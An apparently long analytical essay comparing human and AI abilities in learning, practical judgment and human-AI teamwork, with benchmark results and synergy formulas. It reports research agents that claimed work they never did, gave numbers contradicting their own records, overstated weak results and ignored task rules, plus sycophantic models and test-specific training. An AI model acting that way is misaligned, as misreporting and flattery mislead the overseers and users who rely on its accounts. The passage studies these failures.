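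The gains were positive even though these models are older than the ones that later learned Earthborne Rangers, possibly because the layout of a codebase is a fact that an agent can look up again, while playing a game well takes skill. All of these models have newer successors, so the leaderboard probably understates what current systems can do.

### How much data training needs

People still need far less data than AI to learn. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on at least a thousand times more. Even at 100 million words in 13 years, or about 21,000 a day, a child would need 13,000 years to encounter a thousand times as many.

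The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. Children also see, hear, touch and move, so words are only a small part of what they learn from. Dupoux and colleagues point out that animals inherit a nervous system that already shapes what they can learn and how quickly, whereas a model's weights usually start out random. Evolution has therefore already done for a child some of what training does for a model. A language model also ends up knowing much more than a 13-year-old about law, medicine and programming, so part of the extra data goes toward that extra knowledge.

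A fairer test would measure how much data people and AI each need to reach the same ability. For language, Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing the hours of exposure that AI and children need to speak equally well. Puzzle results hint that some abilities need less than the largest models use. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles. Frieder's system scored 87.22% there with a model that originally had 176 billion weights, over 2,000 times as many. But a small model that solves one type of puzzle still learns far less than a child, who learns to talk, walk and make friends in the same few years.

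This gap matters less to most employers than it might seem, because the developer has already paid for the initial training. A hospital cares about how many examples the AI system needs before it can deal with the new scanner. Astra's results show that a model can need enormous amounts of data in training and still learn a new game in fewer moves than a typical person. The gap matters more where little data exists, such as for a rare disease, because a developer may not be able to collect enough cases to train a model.

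### Learning that stays in the weights

After release, AI systems still lag behind people in lasting learning, the kind that Dupoux and colleagues find most lacking. The systems that improved at ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers did so through their context and notes, and they lose what they learned when the notes are gone.

Notes can replace some of this. A sentence about the streak would probably stop the AI system from marking it. But some skills are hard to write down. The experts who helped build MYCIN, the early medical program, struggled to put what they knew into words, and a child who can ride a bicycle doesn't do it by rereading instructions. Notes also take up limited space in the context, and agents can use that space badly, as the ones that filled theirs with anecdotes did.

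Developers can retrain a model, and they release new ones every few months. A new release may read scans better in general without having been trained on images from one hospital's scanner. But developers can pass what one copy of an AI system learns to every other copy by sharing a file, while each new radiologist has to learn about the streak separately. People's better memory for their own experience therefore doesn't automatically make a hospital's staff better at learning than its software.

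Developers also have reasons not to close this gap completely. Dupoux and colleagues warn that the more freely a system learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps pursuing the intended goals. Epoch adds that an AI system that learned on the job could acquire dangerous abilities after its developer tested it. A hospital would have a similar problem, because software it tested in January might behave differently by June.

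People have therefore kept only part of their advantage in learning. They need less data to start with, and their experience changes them without anyone having to arrange it. They no longer lead at picking up a short, unfamiliar game, and their lead in learning from repeated practice has shrunk. An employer who wants to keep people because they adapt well should check whether the job depends on skills that take months to develop and are hard to write down. If a page of notes would be enough to teach the job, the AI system may learn it just as well.

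## Do people still have better practical judgment?

Experienced workers know some things they couldn't convey in a page of notes, such as when to make an exception. A radiologist may be right to call a patient back over a scan that counts as normal under the guidelines. Lists of human strengths have included judgment since Fitts's in 1951, but people mean different things by the word, and tests can settle only some of their claims about it.

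### Three accounts of judgment

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from scientific knowledge. He observed that young people can be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which people come to know through experience.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar idea to argue against AI. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows an instructor's rule to change gear at a set speed, while an expert recognises the situation and responds without applying a rule. Hubert Dreyfus later described Aristotle's wise person as an expert of this kind. If experts don't follow rules, a program made of rules shouldn't be able to match them.

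A test can refute this claim if it is about performance, and part of it has already failed. Chess was one of the Dreyfus brothers' main examples of expert intuition, and computers now beat every human player. But they were arguing against programs with hand-written rules. Neural networks learn from examples, which is closer to how the brothers thought experts learn. The remaining claim is that handling messy human situations takes a kind of experience that AI lacks. That would be hard to defend if AI systems handled such situations as well as experienced people.

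Brian Cantwell Smith, also a philosopher, contrasts "reckoning" with judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation and pattern recognition, however powerful. Judgment also requires understanding that data are about a real world, deferring to the world when the data conflict with it, and caring about getting it right. Tests can't easily refute this account, because a system could do everything a committed person would do and still, on this view, only be reckoning. The account does suggest that reckoning would go wrong when the data and the world disagree.

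The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use the word more narrowly. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they divide a decision into prediction, which AI makes cheap, and judgment, which means deciding what each outcome is worth. Suppose that calling back a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm and missing a cancer does *w* units. If the software puts the chance of cancer at *p*, then calling the patient back has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and not doing so has an expected cost of *pw*. The hospital should therefore call the patient back when

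**p > 1 / (1 + w)**

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Better software gives a more accurate *p* but doesn't supply *w*. The claim that someone has to choose *w* follows from how the economists define a decision, so no test could refute it. Researchers could still test whether AI can predict the *w* that a particular hospital or patient would choose, and the economists expect machines to learn this where there are enough past decisions.

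Researchers can therefore test how well AI handles difficult cases, but not whether it cares about them or has the authority to decide how much each value counts. Whether an AI can be held accountable for a decision is a separate question. Handling difficult cases takes at least four abilities: doing good work that no program can check, knowing when one is wrong or should ask, staying coherent over a long task, and weighing values in a particular case.

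### Work without an automatic check

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a widely reported study from the University of California, Berkeley, seems to show AI failing at ordinary jobs. Its tasks come from projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed. The best AI system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the hardest ones. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, expects AI to take over routine jobs before jobs that involve many decisions, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型職場任務實測失靈 頂尖技術通過率僅24%* (林, 2026).

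The benchmark provides little evidence about that prediction because it includes only tasks whose results can be checked. The organisers would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept reproducing an existing game, since software can compare the copy with the original. About three quarters of one system's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and the researchers attributed these errors mainly to missing specialist knowledge.

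Scores have risen since. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2%, apparently on the original public tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leaderboard for a revised set of 122 tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 45.9%. Opus 5.5 scores 43.4% on the revised set, which suggests that set may be easier, so comparing 24.0% with 45.9% probably exaggerates the progress.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work, comes closer to testing judgment. Professionals wrote its 130 tasks, which begin as they might at work, with a short request and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant. In one, a clinician wants to discharge a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary weakness of the face. The chart mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could mean a torn artery. Another task is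 to check whether a fund's reports are ready to send. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. Cantwell Smith's distinction matters in cases like this because every later calculation can be correct and the answer still be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 30 configurations tested, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. The median configuration passed 0.6% and 2.5%. To pass, an attempt has to meet every item on a list of typically around 50. Even an agent with a 97% chance of meeting each of 47 items, independently of the others, would pass only 24% of the time (0.97⁴⁷). When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the items, Opus 5.5 passed 62.4% of healthcare attempts and 58.3% of finance attempts. But the items all count equally, so work can pass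 a lenient threshold while getting the most important decision wrong.

AI looks much better on GDPval, where experts compare its work with a professional's. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, up from just under half for the best model in the original results. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

GDPval and DAYJOB score work differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. They also differ in how much they tell the AI:

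| Average per task | GDPval (public tasks) | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the request | 337 | 49 | 81 |
| Files supplied | 1.2 | 20 | 26 |

GDPval measures how well AI does a professional's work after a person has made some of the judgments. Someone who writes a 337-word brief has already decided much of what matters in the task, and OpenAI found that GPT-5 did worse when the prompt didn't say where to find the data or how to approach the problem.

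Research is even more open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

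The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled the authors' own. But they gave up on these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, acknowledges that two papers is a small sample and that the reviewers knew an AI had done the work. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach.

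A larger study had an even worse result. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to their own papers and state what a good follow-up would have to establish. Nine agents were given these conditions in their instructions and wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

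Newer models were more honest. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge, and grading its own papers may have raised its score.

### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A plausible reason to expect such a gap is that when a program can check the answer, developers can have a model attempt the task many times and reward what works. Without such a check, they need a person or another model to judge each attempt, and that judgment may be wrong.

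The evidence for a gap is fairly good. Besides the research studies, METR's November 2026 update found that models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on checkable ones. But for open-ended tasks, Kapoor and colleagues cite the rejection of the two papers, in a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run. That result shows how well agents did at one time, and showing that a gap is growing requires at least two measurements on each side.

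DAYJOB offers some evidence about change, since it tested successive models with the same harness:

| Earlier and later model | Healthcare passes | Finance passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | 8.4% → 24.7% | 11.3% → 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | 1.6% → 3.6% | 5.5% → 9.3% |
| Grok 4.6 → Grok 4.7 | 2.8% → 8.4% | 12.8% → 14.5% |

AI is therefore improving quickly at messy requests, at least when experts can write down afterwards what a good answer should contain. We can't yet see a trend for whole research papers. Every agent in Lee and colleagues' study scored zero on the main measure, and agents could improve a lot before any of them scored above zero.

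Whether a gap is growing also depends on how it is measured. If scores on checkable tasks rise from 30% to 80% while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 2% to 20%, the gap grows from 28 percentage points to 60, which suggests that open-ended tasks are falling further behind. But the open-ended score has also grown tenfold while the checkable score has less than tripled, which suggests that open-ended tasks are catching up.

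The best systems still fail more than half of the tasks in the Berkeley benchmark, even though a program can grade them. Length and the need for specialist knowledge can make a task hard for AI whether or not a program can grade it, so they, rather than poor judgment, may explain some of the failures in open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that there is a gap, but they haven't shown that it is growing.

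### Knowing when something is wrong

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Researchers test AI in the same way, by asking it how sure it is of each answer. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and compute

**Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|**

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose that a program reads 100 scans. It is 90% confident about 60 of them but right about only 45, which is 75%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and right about 24, which is exactly 60%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

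Language models used to do very badly on such tests. Margondai and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models mostly gave confidence ratings of 80–100%, whether or not their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the first leading models tested had errors above 70 points on a similar measure.

Models have since become better at declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its small models on short factual questions:

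| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave no more right answers than the older one, but about a third as many wrong ones. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would have ranked the newer model lower. This makes it hard to argue that machines can't recognize the limits of their knowledge. But when the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more often than right.

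A model can identify a problem and still fail to act on it. On the Bell's palsy task, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning mentioned that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause. It then concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found it reasonable to discharge the patient. A Grok model given the same chart connected the neck pain to a possible arterial injury and recommended emergency tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included the relevant medical knowledge, but the model deferred to the clinician. Such deference may be easier to train away than a lack of knowledge.

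The research agents had a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues had them send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. In Lee and colleagues' study, agents judged their own work too leniently. Having a separate AI check the work may therefore help, but only if the agent acts on the feedback.

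It is less clear whether AI asks for help when it should. DAYJOB instructs agents not to ask for clarification, so a model that would have asked about the diagnosis had to note any doubts in the finished document. A junior doctor could have asked a colleague. A fairer comparison would let the agent ask questions but deduct points for each one, because asking about everything also shows poor judgment.

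### Staying on course

Some early agents could not reliably complete long tasks. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a simple business. Every model tested had some runs in which it got into a loop of failures and never recovered. Running out of context didn't seem to explain this, and the same model could do well in one run and badly in the next.

Agents have managed much bigger projects since then. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* mentions that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Building such a compiler is a long and difficult job, but agents can keep running it to see whether it works.

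The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such test to keep them on track. They had six days, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both finished early with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored rules on exploration time and paper length, so neither paper met the conference's technical requirements.

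Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. A harness can check a paper's length and send it back, or prevent the agent from stopping on the second day. A rule for when to abandon a line of research is much harder to write, because persisting looks stubborn only once it is clear that the idea won't work. The researchers disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early view of the problem.

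### Moral advice

Readers already seem to like AI's judgment on ethical questions. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". A sample of 900 Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

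This is evidence against the view that only people can write sensible moral advice. But readers rated how good the advice seemed, without knowing the people involved or seeing what happened to anyone who followed it. The letter writers had already noticed the dilemma and picked out the facts that mattered, which is often the hardest part in ordinary life.

Another experiment shows that people can rate harmful advice highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people talk to AI models about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses higher in quality and trusted it more. A developer that trained a model to raise such ratings could easily make its moral advice worse.

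None of this shows that Appiah's advice was better. These dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, and a good columnist also knows how to please readers. A better test might be to ask people weeks later whether they regretted following the advice, or to have experts look for considerations that it missed.

Giving good advice is also different from acting well, and training for one can affect the other. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, even though the test put the AI itself in the difficult position. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the score too, but the models did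 no better in separate audits, which suggests that they had learned something about the test but little about how to behave.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true if the results depend heavily on how developers train a model. Lindsey's matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an AI with value judgments. Practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense is needed most in situations that nobody prepared for, and good behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of how an AI will act in those.

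### How good is human judgment?

AI falls short of experts' criteria for open-ended work, but experts might too. Finley and colleagues report how long a professional would need for each DAYJOB task, but not how many professionals would meet all the criteria. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days to work on questions that had taken the human authors months.

Scientific reviewing is one kind of human judgment that researchers have measured well. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees independently review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

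For comparison, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of them, and each would reject three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The real committees, made up of experts judging work in their own field, agreed more often than that, but less often than an author might hope.

Inconsistent reviewers also make it harder to tell when AI has caught up. The two agent-written papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, so other reviewers would probably have rejected them too. But as AI's papers get closer to the standard for acceptance, the verdict will depend more on who reviews them. Evaluators will then need several independent reviewers for each paper, who also judge human papers without knowing which are which.

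## When a combination can beat both partners

A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the result by catching some of its mistakes. For the two together to beat the better partner, they have to get different cases wrong, usually because they have different information or detect different things. When they disagree, either the person or a program that combines their answers also has to be able to identify which answer to follow.

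### A worked example

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each check the same 100 scans for cancer. The AI classifies 90 correctly and the radiologist 80. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to misread a scan whether the radiologist reads it correctly or not.

| Number of scans | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72 | 18 |
| AI wrong | 8 | 2 |

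When two partners give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. A hospital that always picked the right answer in the 26 disagreements would get 98 scans right. It would still get the other two wrong, because both partners give the same wrong answer on them. Ferrario proves that a team can never beat this case-by-case best if it only chooses between its members' answers.

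Always following the AI gives 90 correct answers. Tossing a coin in each disagreement gives 72 + 13 = 85 on average, which is worse than leaving the radiologist out. To improve on the AI alone, the radiologist has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%.

Beating the radiologist's own 80 is much easier, because the radiologist can do it by always following the AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this is the main reason many studies found that AI advice helps people.

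The ceiling falls if the partners tend to get the same scans wrong. Here the AI still gets 90 right and the radiologist 80:

| Scans both get wrong | Best possible result | Disagreements | Right picks needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | More than 20 (67%) |
| 2 (independent errors) | 98 | 26 | More than 18 (69%) |
| 5 | 95 | 20 | More than 15 (75%) |
| 8 | 92 | 14 | More than 12 (86%) |
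| 10 | 90 | 10 | Impossible |

In the last row, the radiologist misreads every scan that the AI misreads, so there is nothing to correct.

A better AI also makes synergy harder. If the AI read 98 scans correctly and the errors were independent, the radiologist would have to pick the right answer in 92% of disagreements to improve on the AI alone. Even if she always picked correctly, the pair would get fewer than two additional scans right.

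### Overruling the AI

Put another way, the team beats the AI's 90 correct scans if more than half of the radiologist's overrulings are right, because each right overruling adds a correct scan and each wrong one removes one. A radiologist who overruled the AI in randomly chosen disagreements would be right only 8 times in 26.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi proved a general version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (October 2026). They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person and that when the two agree, their answer is the final decision. Synergy then occurs if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI. If the person is more accurate, the condition is instead that the person is right more often than wrong when giving way to the AI.

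They compared these conditions with data from seven medical tasks. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
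| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The last three tasks showed synergy, and in all three the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

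Their counts suggest nearly the opposite, that clinicians trusted the AI too little. Across those four tasks, clinicians kept their own wrong answer in 1,339 of the 2,016 cases where only the AI was right, and gave up a right answer in only 169 of the 1,188 cases where only they were right. All four tasks used simulated AI systems, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of real systems.

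The X-ray result shows that the ceiling in the worked example isn't absolute. In 10 of 288 readings, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first, but the clinician's final answer was right. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer made the clinician look again. In 16 other readings, both were right at first and the clinician switched to a wrong answer. Together, these changes left the team with 6 fewer correct readings, far fewer than the 36 it gained from overruling the AI.

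### Formal results and their assumptions

A hospital might get synergy without judging each disagreement if it knows which partner is better at which kind of case. Suppose that half of the 100 scans come from a new scanner. Its pictures are sharper, which helps the radiologist, but the AI learned from the old scanner's images:

| Accuracy | Old scanner | New scanner | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95% | 85% | 90% |
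| Radiologist | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Better partner for each scanner | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |

Ferrario explains that *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into kinds and assumes that, for each kind, the team's error rate lies between the two partners' error rates. The paper proves that synergy is then impossible if one partner is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if each partner's error rate is the same for every kind.

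People may still have a role when an AI has the better average, because dividing the cases more finely may reveal some that people handle better. The original worked example has eight such scans, but the hospital needs some way to recognise them. The assumption about error rates also excludes teams whose discussion leads to an answer that neither partner had.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved a more pessimistic result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, for yes-or-no questions and partners who give calibrated probabilities. As Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, combining the partners' predictions can't reliably beat both partners without information about how those predictions are related, except under restrictive conditions.

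Good calibration isn't enough to tell us how to combine two partners' estimates. Suppose a hospital's radiologist gives 100 scans a 70% chance of cancer, and 70 of them do show cancer. The AI gives 100 scans a 20% chance, and 20 of them do. If 20 scans are in both groups, all 20 could show cancer, or none could, and both partners would still be perfectly calibrated. A rule that uses only the two percentages must treat these 20 scans alike, so it gets all of them wrong in one of the two situations. Past cases with known diagnoses would show which situation the hospital is in.

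In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence of people and image-recognition networks classifying 4,800 blurred or distorted pictures. The model estimated that confidence scores had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, but about 0.7 between two people or two machines. Pairing a person with a machine therefore usually added more information than pairing two people or two machines.

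The mathematics shows how much this matters. Let a partner's ability, *d*, be how far apart its scores for right and wrong labels are, compared with how much those scores vary. If a person and a machine have abilities *d_H* and *d_M* and their scores have correlation ρ, the best combination has ability *r*, where

**r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ²)**

This assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and vary equally for both partners. For two equally able machines, it simplifies to 2*d*²/(1 + ρ). With *d* = 1 and ρ = 0.7, this is 1.18. Replacing one machine with an equally able person, at ρ = 0.4, raises it to 1.43. But if the person's ability is only 0.7, it is 1.11, and the hospital would do better with a second machine. The person needs about 79% of the machine's ability to be the better choice.

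Steyvers and colleagues compare a mixed pair with two people or two machines. This is a stricter test than the usual definition of synergy, which compares the pair with one partner working alone. Under the formula, an ideal combination never does worse than a single machine, because the gain in *r*² is (*d_H* − ρ*d_M*)²/(1 − ρ²), which is never negative. An ideal combination can always ignore a partner who adds nothing, but it is much less clear whether a person looking at an AI's advice can do the same.

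A program can often use each partner's confidence to choose between their answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, an older language model. Each was given a research summary and an altered copy, and had to pick the one that reported the real result. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but adding a person improved every team of models. A person and a model also did better together than two models did.

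When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only the answers, adding a person no longer reliably helped. Including confidence made no such difference in a test with distorted pictures, partly because the machines' confidence was nearly always very high.

Yáñez and colleagues chose weaker models and test questions on which the gap between people and models was smaller, because a large gap can prevent synergy. Their result shows that a slightly less accurate person can help a model, but it doesn't show that people would improve the performance of today's best models.

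### Counting the same evidence twice

People often combine advice worse than a statistical model would. One reason is *correlation neglect*, the tendency to treat opinions based on shared evidence as if they were independent.

Suppose a radiologist thinks cancer and no cancer are equally likely before looking at a scan. A shadow on the scan favours cancer by 3 to 1, but the patient's history favours a harmless explanation by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of cancer. An AI that sees only the scan then reports odds of 3 to 1 because of the same shadow, which tells the radiologist nothing new. But if the radiologist treats the report as fresh evidence and multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. Counting the shadow twice makes the radiologist overestimate the chance of cancer, even though the AI read the shadow correctly.

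Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when this makes people less accurate. In their model, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and τ is how much evidence a partner has in total. If the person trusts the AI fully but ignores the overlap, its advice does harm when

**τ_AI < (2λ − 1) × τ_person**

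Advice can therefore do harm only if the person already has more than half of the AI's evidence. A similar formula gives the point at which the AI does better alone. For a person who is 80% accurate, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Share of the AI's evidence the person already has | Advice does harm if the AI's accuracy is below | The AI does better alone if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
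| 30% | Never | 90% |
| 50% | Never | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 77% | 81% |

Synergy occurs only between the values in the last two columns, so more overlap leaves less room for it. Developers could increase that room by training an AI on what its users tend to miss, even if the AI's accuracy stays the same.

Trusting the AI less can also protect people who ignore overlap. If they give its evidence half the weight it deserves, its advice can do harm only when the overlap is above 75%. But they also benefit less from a strong AI, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner.

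Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and gave a final answer. In the 2,199 cases analysed, accuracy rose from 61% on the first answer to 82% on the final one. People with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. People with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, too small a difference to count as synergy.

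The main problem was that participants trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The estimated overlap was small, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect.

The model predicts that people who don't notice the overlap can do worse with AI, but the ChatBench participants were far from the conditions that would produce this result. MIT's November 2026 press release, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, has a different emphasis and presents the prediction as a key finding.

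The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's using the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question. When the two disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer about 92% of the time, while real participants chose it 70% of the time. The rule raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but the team was still slightly less accurate than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the participants, probably because the participants could read Llama's explanations and spot bad reasoning. So telling people to trust AI more helps only when the AI is strong.

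There is better evidence of correlation neglect among radiologists, who look at the same image as the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Some assessed the same patients in all four setups, with at least two weeks between repeats to make them less likely to remember the earlier reading. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, since many of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

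The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have been more accurate than 86% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average its predictions didn't make them more accurate. Clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was unsure. For example, when the AI gave a condition a 20–60% chance, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although properly combining the evidence would have lowered them.

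Too little trust can't explain this by itself, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (0.26) and also treated its reading as independent of their own. That weight is close to the 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated, even though the tasks and AI systems were very different.

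Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The AI they studied was an image classifier published in 2019 that gave only probabilities. A newer system that explained what it saw might make the overlap easier to notice, though a persuasive explanation could also lead people to trust the system when it is wrong.

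### Synergy as a yes-or-no measure

In a January 2026 critique, Ferrario and colleagues list several things that the definition of synergy leaves out, and they object to using synergy as a pass mark. In the worked example, a team that read 91 scans correctly would pass, and so would one that read 98. A pass also doesn't show whether the result will last once the developer updates the AI or the radiologists get used to it.

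They propose treating synergy as one piece of evidence about whether a team is reliable. Their approach comes from *computational reliabilism*, the philosophical view that people can be justified in believing the output of a computer-based process if the process has a good record and sound practices around it. On this view, reliability is a matter of degree. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis could consider whether similar teams had outperformed their members, whether the results held up after updates, whether the test measured the right thing, and whether the staff had suitable training and oversight.

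Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", which weighs the gain against the resources it requires, and they offer a checklist of what studies should report. Suppose that working with the AI raises the number of correct readings from 90 to 92 out of 100 but takes the radiologist five extra minutes per scan. Each additional correct reading then takes more than four hours of the radiologist's time. The hospital might get more from those hours by having the radiologist see other patients.

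Their proposal is better than a pass mark, but it may still give synergy too much weight as evidence of reliability. A team can show synergy and still be wrong most of the time, while a team that scores 89 when its AI alone scores 90 shows none. A patient should prefer the second team. Synergy matters more to the hospital deciding whether to keep both partners on the task.

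## What experiments on human-AI combinations have found

Hundreds of experiments have compared people working with AI to people working without it. On average, AI helps them. Far fewer experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### The average result

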